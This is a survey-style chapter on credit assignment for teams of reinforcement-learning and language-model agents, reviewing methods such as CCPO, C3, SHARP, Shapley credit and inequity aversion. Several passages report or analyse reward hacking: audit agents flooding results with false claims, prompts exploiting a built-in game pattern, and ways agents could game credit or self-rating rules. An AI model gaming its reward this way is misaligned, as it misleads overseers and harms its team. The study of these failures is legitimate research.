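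Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three football tasks and three small StarCraft-like battles. Agents trained with it earned more reward than agents trained with four other ways of dividing the reward, including an equal split over all steps and agents. In the football tasks, they matched or beat agents that received the environment's frequent rewards directly. Removing the information about how the episode ended made the results worse and less stable.

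Kapoor and colleagues also claim that TAR² preserves the best policies because it is a form of potential-based shaping. But their potential depends on the final reward and the shares from that particular episode, not just on the state, so the theorem about potential-based shaping doesn't cover it. Agents can also influence the rewards they receive. Suppose an agent can either get half of a total of 100 or do more of the visible work itself and get 80% of a total of 90. It would receive 50 or 72. If the team reward is added on top, as in their formal definition, it would receive 150 or 162, so it would still prefer the smaller total. A second proof, that the direction of learning stays the same, treats a factor that varies between episodes as a constant. The test results are good evidence that TAR² speeds up learning on these tasks, but they don't show that it leaves the agents' goals unchanged.

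*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a network to replace the environment's rare rewards with frequent ones. Given pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, the network learns to assign a higher total to the one that earned more real reward. Abboud and Gal prove that equilibria stay the same if the environment has no randomness and the learned reward ranks every possible course of events exactly as the real one does.

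The second condition matters because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the learned reward gives them 0, 9 and 10. The ranking is the same, but a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, has a true value of 2, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. Under the learned reward, the gamble is still worth 2 but the middle outcome is worth 9, so the preference is reversed.

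In tests with 8, 16 and 32 agents navigating a grid, ARMS mostly outperformed both unshaped rewards and a distance-based potential when the real reward arrived only every 20 steps, but it gave no advantage when the real reward was frequent. Some agents got stuck stepping back and forth to collect a small reward half the time. The reward network's training data then contained little except this behaviour, so it learned nothing about better alternatives until Abboud and Gal increased exploration.

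### Help that nobody sees

All these methods have to learn from experience which actions helped. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) presents a small task in which this is hard. Two agents in a grid world each have a door to open, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets another 1 when both doors are open. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it for the other. An agent sees only the nine cells around it, so one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key for the other agent a *hidden gift*.

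An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, so this isn't a social dilemma. Yet in the basic version, every method tested, including COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, produced agents that opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. (MAPPO uses a central critic without a counterfactual baseline and limits how far each update can move a policy.) COMA, VDN and QMIX agents dropped the key less often than random agents and did badly at opening their own doors, though MAPPO agents did learn to open theirs. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

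A counterfactual baseline compares the value of dropping the key with the value of keeping it, but the critic has to learn that difference first. Suppose that early in training, the partner finds a dropped key and opens its door only 2% of the time. Dropping the key is then worth 0.02 to the agent that drops it. The critic has to detect this small difference in rewards that arrive many steps later, while both agents' policies keep changing. If it estimates the two values as equal, the advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about dropping the key. Malenfant and Richards suggest that in methods that share value estimates, agents that drop the key too early and earn nothing can also make dropping it look like a mistake in general.

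Plain policy-gradient agents with separate critics did learn to open both doors much more often than random agents when each agent also received its own previous action as an input. Their networks had a memory, so they could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The specialised multi-agent methods still failed with the same information. The plain agents' success varied a good deal between runs, and Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a correction to each agent's update that accounts for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. The correction doesn't require access to that policy, but the agent must receive its individual and shared rewards separately.

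## Credit assignment in teams of language-model agents

Several language models can work as a team by passing messages. One might plan how to solve a maths problem and another carry out the plan. A program then marks the final answer right or wrong, and the simplest training method uses that mark as the reward for the whole team. A good plan followed by an arithmetic mistake therefore gets no more reward than a useless plan.

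### Messages as actions

COMA's counterfactual baseline averages over every action an agent could have taken, which is impossible when the actions are messages. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token messages, so a designer can only sample a few alternatives. The reward also usually arrives once, after the last message.

In the bar problem, a designer could measure one visitor's effect by deleting that visitor from the record and recalculating G. Deleting a message from a conversation isn't enough, because the agents that read it would have written something else without it. To measure the message's effect, the designer has to regenerate the rest of the conversation without it.

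Credit assignment is easier with text than it was in StarCraft, which can't return to an earlier moment. A program can restore a conversation by giving the models the same text again, so it can often try a different response from that point instead of training a critic to predict the result.

### Running the team without one agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, applied the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, has four steps:

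1. The team answers each question several times (four in their experiments).
2. The Solver answers the same question the same number of times without seeing any reasoning from the Thinker.
3. The program pairs each team answer with a solo answer. The Thinker's raw credit is the team's score minus the solo score.
4. The program rescales these credits and compares them with the average for that question, and the learning algorithm then makes messages with above-average credit more likely.

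The Solver needs a different rule, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. Its reward is a weighted mix of the team's score and its solo score. The more the Thinker has helped in the past, the more weight the team's score gets.

The solo score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it leaves the Thinker's goal unchanged, as with COMA's baseline. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction can also make learning less noisy than the raw team score. However, their main learning algorithm, GRPO, never uses the raw score, because it already subtracts the average over all answers to the same question. After that step, the solo scores seem to add noise. Take four invented runs:

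| Run | Team's score | Paired solo score | Thinker's raw credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The team was right in runs 1, 2 and 4, but the Thinker gets more credit for run 2 only because the Solver happened to fail in the solo attempt paired with it. If the program subtracted the average solo score instead, it would subtract the same number from every run, and that number would cancel when each run is compared with the average. So any real gain from CCPO may come mostly from the Solver's reward, which also encourages it to do well alone.

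CCPO's measured gains over the team reward are small. Li and colleagues compared the two by training four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on school competition maths. On MATH500, CCPO solved 5 to 11 more of the 500 problems (1.0 to 2.2 percentage points). Across all five maths tests, it did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons they report. The largest loss was on AMC23, a competition test, where one model scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the team reward. With a different learning algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the team reward. Each result comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

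CCPO also uses more computation than the team reward. Four team runs take eight messages, and the four solo runs add another four, so each question needs 50% more messages. In the comparisons, training with the team reward got no extra computation to make up for this.

### Trying other messages at the same point

Removing an agent measures what its presence is worth, whereas training needs to know which of its possible messages are better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compared messages directly with a method called C3:

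1. The team works through a task while the program records everything each agent reads and writes.
2. The program goes back to one agent's turn and has the same model write several alternative messages from the same starting text.
3. After each alternative, the other agents continue to the end, once or several times, and the program records the final scores.
4. The credit for a message is its average final score minus the average for the other messages written at that point.

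In the training runs, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each question, and an Actor wrote four solutions from each plan. A plan's credit is the fraction of its solutions that are correct minus the same fraction for the other plan. If three of the four solutions to plan A are correct but only one of the four for plan B, plan A's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan B's is −0.5. The Actor gets credit for each solution, equal to that solution's score minus the average score of the other three solutions to the same plan. A correct solution to plan A scores 1 and the other three average 2/3, so its credit is 1/3. The wrong solution to plan A has a credit of 0 − 1 = −1.

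The alternatives come from the agent's own policy, so their average estimates the same quantity as COMA's baseline, but C3 computes it from real outcomes, without a critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. This condition holds in their experiments, where agents read only the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. It also holds if the program draws random events afresh each time, but it fails if, say, an agent has changed a database that the program can't restore. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of credit assignment in which Zhang writes that repeating the earlier text is not enough unless the underlying state is restored too.

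They also analysed the bias from removing an agent. The agents that come later read something different from what they normally would, and averaging over more runs doesn't remove the resulting error. The error is the same for every message at a given point, so it doesn't change which message looks best there, but it does affect comparisons of credit between agents.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a critic could do as well. They ranked alternative messages by their average score over 16 continuations and used this ranking as a reference. C3's ranking from four separate continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

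These correlations are for a team of two. In longer teams, it can be much harder to tell which opening message is best. Chen and colleagues gave each opening message four continuations, split them into two halves, and checked how well the rankings from the two halves agreed:

| Team | Turns | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 |
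| Four-turn workflow | 4 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 4 | 0.28 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 |

The four-turn workflow did better than the three-agent chain, so length is not the only cause. The main factor is how much the choice of opening message affects the final score. The variance in the messages' true values fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain, while the noise only about doubled. By these figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain. Running that many may not be worthwhile if the choice of message barely affects the score.

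Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team, using a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared C3 with the critic-based MAPPO and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the results over five training runs were:

| Test | C3 | MAGRPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.8% | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
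| CMATH | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

The gain is large on MATH500 but almost zero on the two easier tests, CMATH and GSM8K. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 raised the average over four tests by 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, with one trained model for each method. Part of the larger gain under the tight limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it.

Chen and colleagues found that C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO with the longer limit, despite C3's reruns. C3 generates two plans and eight solutions per question, for a total of ten messages, while eight separate team runs need 16. It saves messages by using each plan for four solutions, but this means the team tries only two plans per question instead of eight.

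### Combining several rewards

Some teams have a planner that divides a question into subtasks and workers that use tools such as web search to complete them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method for these teams called SHARP. It adds up three rewards for each agent:

reward_i = α·(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + β·(agent i's credit) + γ·(average validity of agent i's tool calls)

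The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. To calculate a worker's credit, the program masks that worker's part of the run and checks whether the final answer changes between right and wrong. The credit is 1 if the answer becomes wrong without the worker, −1 if it becomes right, and 0 if nothing changes. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. The program then compares each agent's total reward with its rewards in other runs on the same question.

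SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but its credit is a difference reward. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a credit of 0, while the Shapley value would give each one half. If the answer needs both workers, each gets a credit of 1 instead of one half. The difference reward needs one extra evaluation per worker, while the Shapley value needs one for every subset of the team.

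Giving the planner its workers' average credit may discourage useful backups. Suppose the answer is right only when at least one worker finds an essential fact, and each worker independently finds it 80% of the time. With one worker, the answer is right 80% of the time and the average credit is 0.8. With two, the answer is right 96% of the time, but each worker is essential only when it succeeds and the other fails, so the average credit falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Leaving the tool reward aside, the planner earns more by sending one worker if the weight on its credit is more than a quarter of the weight on a right answer.

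The experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, for every role. On four tests that require searching for information and combining it, SHARP scored an average of 32.6, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar team trained with a shared reward, and 27.9 for a single trained agent. SHARP's lead over MATPO was 3.8 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several facts, and 0.2 points on FRAMES. The paper also claims an average improvement of 14% over multi-agent systems, but that average includes several weaker systems.

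On MuSiQue, giving credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.0 to 47.6, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0. Giving it to both raised it to 50.8, so the two credits seem to work better together. The share of workers whose removal would improve the answer fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, while the share whose removal would harm it rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. For the remaining 83% or so, removal made no difference, so their credit was zero and the extra evaluations provided nothing to learn from.

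### Paying for claims in a document audit

When a team submits a list of findings, a designer can calculate exact Shapley values without rerunning the agents. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to search software documentation containing 20 planted contradictions. Each agent submitted pairs of passages that it claimed contradicted each other, and the group's result was the combined list without duplicates. The program scores a smaller group by leaving out the other agents' claims.

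In one of their examples, there are four contradictions to find. A true claim adds 0.25 to the group's score, and a false one subtracts 0.0625. The three reward rules then pay:

| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims P and Q | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| True claim P and one false claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three false claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

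Rewarding each agent for its own success rewards claim P twice, because two agents found it. The team reward gives the third agent as much as the others, although all its claims were false. The Shapley values split the credit for P between the two agents that found it, penalize each agent for its own false claims, and add up to the group's score of 0.25.

For the main experiment, they scored groups by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of claims that are true) and *recall* (the share of contradictions found). Each agent's reward combined the group's score with its Shapley value. Agents also passed half of any positive Shapley value to teammates whose messages they had cited, but in a separate test, Shapley values alone worked about as well. After 40 training steps, groups of four had these results on new documents:

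| Reward in training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Approximate number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 4 |
| Own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 9 |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% | 11 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% | 3 |

The last column is a rough calculation from precision and recall. Agents trained on their own success or on the team reward made more than twice as many claims as untrained ones, and most of the extra claims were false. Those trained with Shapley credit made slightly fewer claims and found more contradictions. In groups of eight, the benefit almost disappeared, with an F1 of 20.1% with Shapley credit and 19.5% without training.

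He and colleagues explain the flood of claims by working out when an extra claim is worth making. If a group makes r claims, h of them true, and there are t contradictions to find, F1 is 2h/(r + t). A claim with probability q of being true raises the expected score when

2(h + q)/(r + t + 1) > 2h/(r + t), which simplifies to q > h/(r + t) = F1/2

With an F1 of 10.5%, a claim is therefore worth making if it has more than about a 5% chance of being true. This helps explain why agents made so many poor claims, but not why Shapley credit led them to make fewer. During the first ten training steps with Shapley credit, the number of claims per run rose from 3.6 to 4.8 and precision fell from 25% to 20%, so the improvement must have come later.

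The choice of score can matter as much as how credit is divided. Recall doesn't penalize false claims, so any claim that might be true is worth making. When He and colleagues rewarded agents for their own recall, claims rose from 0.8 to 36 per run within about 30 steps, and precision fell from 34% to 5%. A stricter score deducted half as much for a false claim as it awarded for a true one, so only claims with more than a one-in-three chance of being true were worth making. Training on Shapley credit under this score raised precision from 28% to about 50%, but the agents made only one or two claims per run and missed contradictions they could have found.

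### Paying for information that helps someone else

In the audit, each agent's work appeared in the group's result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies useful work that an agent must give something up to do and that the other agents can't see. Economists call the incentive to skip such work *moral hazard* in teams, following a 1982 analysis by Bengt Holmström.

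In Malenfant's game, each of two agents must choose from a list of options with known values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. First, each agent either answers an easy question for 0.35 points or gives up 0.10 points to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. An agent that learns this can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, both agents choose. Each agent earns 0.15 points for choosing the best safe option, and the team gets a bonus if both do. The game's overall score is the average of the two agents' scores.

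Paying for the information reduces an agent's own reward by 0.45 in total, because the agent also gives up the easy question. To isolate this incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team earned a bonus of 1.0 if the agent paid and nothing if it didn't. Paying then always benefits the team, but the agent ends up worse off if its share of the bonus is less than 45%.

Some models followed this incentive closely. As Malenfant varied the cost, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from never paying to always paying as the share rose past almost exactly the predicted value, with an average error of 0.013. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, paid in 98% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46% of such decisions. In their explanations, the two Anthropic models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority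 to protecting the partner.

Malenfant then tested training that rewards the game's overall score. He used GEPA, a method for improving prompts in which each model reviews its past attempts and their scores, then rewrites its own instructions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22% team success to 100%, but it almost stopped paying for information. Its new instructions relied on a pattern that Malenfant had deliberately built into the game: the most valuable option was always the unsafe one. When he removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he made the least valuable option unsafe, it fell to zero.

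His alternative, called CREDIT, also rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights. It creates four versions of each game that look identical to the agents but differ in which of the two most valuable options on each list is unsafe. The program replays each version twice, once with the agent paying for information and once with the agent taking its best alternative. The agent's credit is the smallest gain from paying across the four versions, or zero if there is any version in which paying doesn't help.

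This test is demanding. If both agents warn each other and choose correctly, the overall score is 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If one agent answers its own question instead and its partner chooses wrongly, the score is 0.20, so the warning would have raised it by 0.35. But if the partner chooses correctly without a warning, the score is 0.775, so the warning would have lowered it by 0.225. A partner that always picks the most valuable option is right in two of the four versions, so the agent's credit is zero.

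Other parts of the method can still favour paying. The method judges prompts by the team's score in the worst of the four versions. That score is 0.55 if both agents pay and use the warnings, and at most 0.35 if both answer their own questions and choose wrongly. Earlier stages also train finding, sending and using the information as separate steps.

With CREDIT, Muse Spark and Claude Opus paid, sent correct warnings and succeeded in every test game, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B paid 99% of the time, but its teams often failed to pass on or use what they had learned. They succeeded in only 42% of games with the original pattern, compared with 3% after GEPA.

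With the new prompts, Claude Opus also paid every time the least valuable option was the unsafe one, although the replays found no game in which this helped. In such a game, two agents that answer their own questions and still choose correctly score 1.0, compared with 0.55 if both pay. CREDIT made the models cooperate more reliably, but it lowered their scores in games where they didn't need to cooperate.

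### Could agents exploit these credit rules?

None of these experiments let agents act strategically against the rule that calculated their credit. Li and colleagues leave adversarial teammates to future work. The agents in the C3 and SHARP experiments had no competing interests and could not make agreements. In Malenfant's study, models responded to payoffs, and GEPA found a shortcut to a high score, but no agent tried to manipulate how CREDIT assessed it. The audit comes closest, because its agents learned through ordinary training to make claims that raised their own reward and hurt the group, without needing to plan or deceive.

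Some of the rules appear vulnerable to manipulation. Under Shapley credit, an agent that copies a true claim gets part of the credit while adding nothing to the group's result. He and colleagues say that Shapley credit removes the incentive to copy because agents who report the same finding split the credit, but in their three-agent example, the third agent would gain 0.083 by copying claim P, at the expense of the two agents that found it. A difference reward would give the third agent nothing for the copy. The copying agent could also leave out the citation to avoid passing on half of a positive share.

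Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent with a larger share of the combined ratings gets a bonus when the team is right and a penalty when it is wrong. An agent could raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7 by praising itself or criticising its partner. With the default settings, and without an optional step that compares ratings across runs, this would raise its reward by 0.04 when the team is right and lower it by 0.04 when the team is wrong. If the team is right 80% of the time, the agent gains 0.024 on average without improving any answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may be exploitable, but they didn't test whether models learn to inflate them.

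Under CCPO, a Thinker would look more valuable if the Solver became unable to work alone. The Solver's reward includes its solo score, which discourages this. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training, accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the three models they tested, so the Solvers had not become dependent on the Thinker.

Like COMA, C3 gives no such advantage to an agent that makes itself indispensable, but this protection depends on whether the program can restore the starting point. An agent that can save files or change a website could affect later events in ways that a rerun doesn't reproduce, and C3 could then give it the wrong credit.

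## Inequity aversion as an added reward

*Inequity aversion* is an intrinsic reward that penalises an agent when its payoff differs from those of other agents. This changes selfish agents' goals, whereas credit assignment leaves them unchanged and so doesn't resolve a social dilemma.

The formula comes from economics. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people in some experiments share money or punish free riders at their own expense, yet act selfishly in competitive markets. They proposed that some people maximise

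U_i = r_i − α_i/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β_i/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is player i's payoff, N is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players. The first penalty, often called envy, applies when others have more than player i and is weighted by α. The second, often called guilt, applies when others have less and is weighted by β.

Suppose three agents get payoffs of 10, 4 and 4. The agent with 10 is 6 ahead of both others, so its guilt penalty is β/2 × (6 + 6) = 6β. Each agent with 4 is 6 behind one agent and level with the other, so its envy penalty is α/2 × (6 + 0) = 3α. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the payoff of 10 is worth 7 to the agent that gets it, and each payoff of 4 is worth 1.

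Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1, because they consider it implausible that a player who was ahead would throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, as a player with a β of 1 would be willing to do. They set no upper limit on α.

An agent can often reduce these penalties by harming the group. Suppose one of the agents with 4 can give up 1 to cut the richest agent's payoff from 10 to 4. It is left with 3 while the other two have 4 each, so its reward after the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2, compared with 1 before. The agent therefore makes the cut, although the group's total falls from 18 to 11. The formula doesn't contain G, so the reward isn't factored. Whether the reward helps the group depends on which ways of reducing inequality are available.

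### When guilt makes contributing worthwhile

In the five-agent contribution game, an agent always gains 0.6 by holding back. If the other four contribute and it holds back, it gets 1.6 and each of them gets 0.6, so it is 1 ahead of each of them and its guilt penalty is β. If it also contributes, all five get 1 and there is no penalty. Contributing is therefore at least as good when 1 ≥ 1.6 − β, so β must be at least 0.6.

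With fewer contributors, there are fewer agents to feel guilty towards, and an agent that contributes also falls behind those that don't:

| Others who contribute | Guilt penalty for holding back | Envy penalty for contributing | Smallest sufficient β if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | β | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75β | 0.25α | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5β | 0.5α | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.25β | 0.75α | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | α | none |

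If all five agents have a β above 0.6, "everyone contributes" becomes a Nash equilibrium. "Nobody contributes" remains one, because an agent that contributed alone would lose 0.6 and fall behind everyone else. Guilt therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which the agents still have to reach the equilibrium where everyone contributes.

If one of the five is selfish and never contributes, each of the others has at most three fellow contributors. With no envy and a β of 0.9, the four keep contributing and get 0.6 each, while the free rider gets 1.6. If α is at least β, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, they would need a β of at least 1.2 to keep contributing, so at 0.9 all four stop. Fehr and Schmidt found that a single selfish player can sometimes stop everyone else from contributing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equity. They also found that a few inequity-averse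 players can sometimes give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. In experiments with people, cooperation stays stable when players can punish free riders.

### Extending the formula to games over time

The formula compares final payoffs, but learning agents receive rewards at different steps. If a program compared only the rewards from the current step, an agent would incur a penalty for eating an apple just after its neighbour had eaten one. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by giving each agent a *reward trace*, a running total in which old rewards gradually fade:

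e_i,t = γλ·e_i,t−1 + r_i,t

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent's reward at step t is then

u_i,t = r_i,t − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_j,t − e_i,t, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(e_i,t − e_j,t, 0)

The guilt term in the original paper has a misprint. Its first trace has the index j instead of i, so the term compares agent j's trace with itself and would always be zero. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected form above.

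Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. This β can work despite being far below the threshold of 0.6 in the contribution game, because a reward stays in the trace after the agent has received it and adds to the penalty at every step until it fades.

Hughes and colleagues don't give their value of λ. Demir and colleagues used a λ of 0.9 and a γ of 0.99. With these values, the trace keeps 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 of its value from one step to the next, so a reward of 1 adds 1 + 0.891 + 0.794 + …, or about 9.2, to the trace summed over time. For an agent that is ahead of everyone, a β of 0.05 therefore subtracts about 0.46 for each unit of reward, ignoring the discounting of later penalties.

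If the agents played the contribution game at every step with these traces, the threshold for β would drop from 0.6 to 0.6/9.2, or about 0.065. A β of 0.05 would be enough if λ were above about 0.93. The sensible upper limit on β drops as well. With a λ of 0.9 and a β above about 0.11, an agent that was ahead would do better to leave an apple uneaten even if nobody else could ever eat it. Envy grows in the same way, so with an α of 5, falling one apple behind everyone else lowers an agent's total reward by about 46.

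### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two games that other researchers have since used widely. In each game, five agents move around a grid, see only a 15-by-15 window and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Each agent can also fire a beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of an agent it hits by 50.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field. An agent therefore does best by staying among the apples while others clean.

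In *Harvest*, apples are present from the start, and they regrow faster when other apples are nearby. The chance that an apple regrows at an empty spot is 5% per step if there are at least three apples within two squares, 2% if there are two and 0.5% if there is one. If no apples are left nearby, none ever grow back there. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples in each patch, but each agent gains by taking them before the others do.

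Both games are *intertemporal* social dilemmas, in which defecting pays more over the next few steps and the harm to the group builds up later. Agents trained on their own apples alone did badly in both. Adding guilt or envy had very different effects in the two games:

| Added penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, in all five agents | Two agents clean regularly, and the group's total reward is much higher | Small improvement |
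| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt worked in Cleanup only if a large share of the agents had it. In Harvest, one envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining agents that took too many. Each fine reduced the group's total reward by the equivalent of 51 apples, so although the group ate many more apples than selfish agents did, it lost much of that gain to fines.

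When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. A delay shouldn't much change the total penalty an agent receives in an episode for behaving a given way, so the incentives stay roughly the same. The penalties therefore seem to work largely by helping agents learn, because they come soon after the behaviour that causes them, whereas the damage to the river or the orchard shows up much later.

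### Why the two games differ

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning the river, because it then eats less and more apples grow for everyone else. Envy gives no comparable incentive to clean. Fining a free rider narrows the gap but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples uneaten, which has an unpredictable effect on inequality. A spared apple might help more apples grow, or another agent might eat it a moment later. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt is therefore a noisy guide to sustainable behaviour. A fine from an envious agent gives a clearer signal because it arrives while the fined agent is taking too many apples.

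Hughes and colleagues' other explanation is that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Guilt can sustain cooperation only once several agents are already cooperating, as the thresholds in the contribution game also show. In Harvest, agents first learn to defect, so an envious agent has defectors to fine.

This argument assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might: agents may cooperate more when they avoid the agent that fines, and agents that fine may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. But the envy term depends only on which agents are ahead. In Harvest these are often the agents depleting the orchard, but an agent that got ahead by finding dense patches and leaving enough apples to regrow would also attract fines.

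In a simpler game, Hughes and colleagues saw envy lead agents to destroy a neighbour's apples. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, while selfish agents never did because it gained them nothing. In a companion game, agents with the guilt term gave away their own apples.

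More capable agents would probably be better at finding the way to reduce inequality that takes the least from their own reward. In a two-player game, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that a player who is behind will give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by more than (1 + α)/α, provided this doesn't put the other player behind. With an α of 5, that threshold is 1.2. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 50 from its target for each 1 the user gives up, which is far above the threshold.

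### Exploitation and missing information

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, because these agents can sustain cooperation only if most of the group shares their guilt. The designer also has to decide how many agents should have each penalty, and the right mix differs between games. A later section covers what happens when agents with cooperative rewards meet agents without them.

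The penalties also depend on outcomes, not intentions. If apples appear at random, a lucky agent looks the same as a greedy one. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this causes problems in highly random environments.

Another difficulty is that agents need to know one another's rewards. In the experiments, every agent observed all the others' reward traces at every step. Hughes and colleagues give privacy as one reason a designer might be unable to use the group's total reward, but inequity aversion needs each agent's individual reward, which is more revealing. If delivery robots came from rival companies, for example, each company might have good reason to keep its robots' rewards secret. If agents had to report their rewards, one that was ahead could avoid penalties by understating its reward.

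### When equal rewards are the wrong target

The penalties treat any difference in reward as a sign that someone is behaving unfairly. This makes sense only if agents have the same abilities and opportunities. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners. Their payoffs are minus the number of years they serve, and agent 2 always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction:

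| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Agent 2 is 5 behind when both cooperate, but 2 behind if it defects while agent 1 cooperates. With an envy weight of 1, agent 2's outcome is worth −6 − 5 = −11 if it cooperates and −5 − 2 = −7 if it defects, so it gains 4 by defecting, compared with 1 without envy. If agent 1 has a guilt weight of 0.5, it does best to cooperate whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 therefore cooperates and agent 2 defects, and together they serve eight years instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

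Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. The first is to compare how well each agent is doing by its own standards. The program rescales an agent's trace using the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

ê_i = (e_i − lowest e_i) ÷ (highest e_i − lowest e_i)

If the program rescales the prisoners' payoffs in the same way, both agents get 0.67 when they cooperate, so there is no penalty. If agent 2 defects while agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gets 1, agent 1 gets 0, and agent 2 receives the guilt penalty. Because the rescaled gap is never more than 1, the guilt weight has to be larger than before. Here it must be above 1 to outweigh the year that agent 2 saves by defecting.

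The second correction multiplies both weights by a number specific to each agent, so that agents with more influence over the environment receive stronger penalties. The designer has to choose these numbers, which ranged from 4 to 13.5 in the experiments with inequity aversion.

With the third correction, an agent no longer needs to observe everyone. It learns the traces of the agents it can currently see. For the rest, it takes the most recent estimate from an agent within view. This is more realistic, but it depends on agents passing on accurate information, and they could not lie in the experiments.

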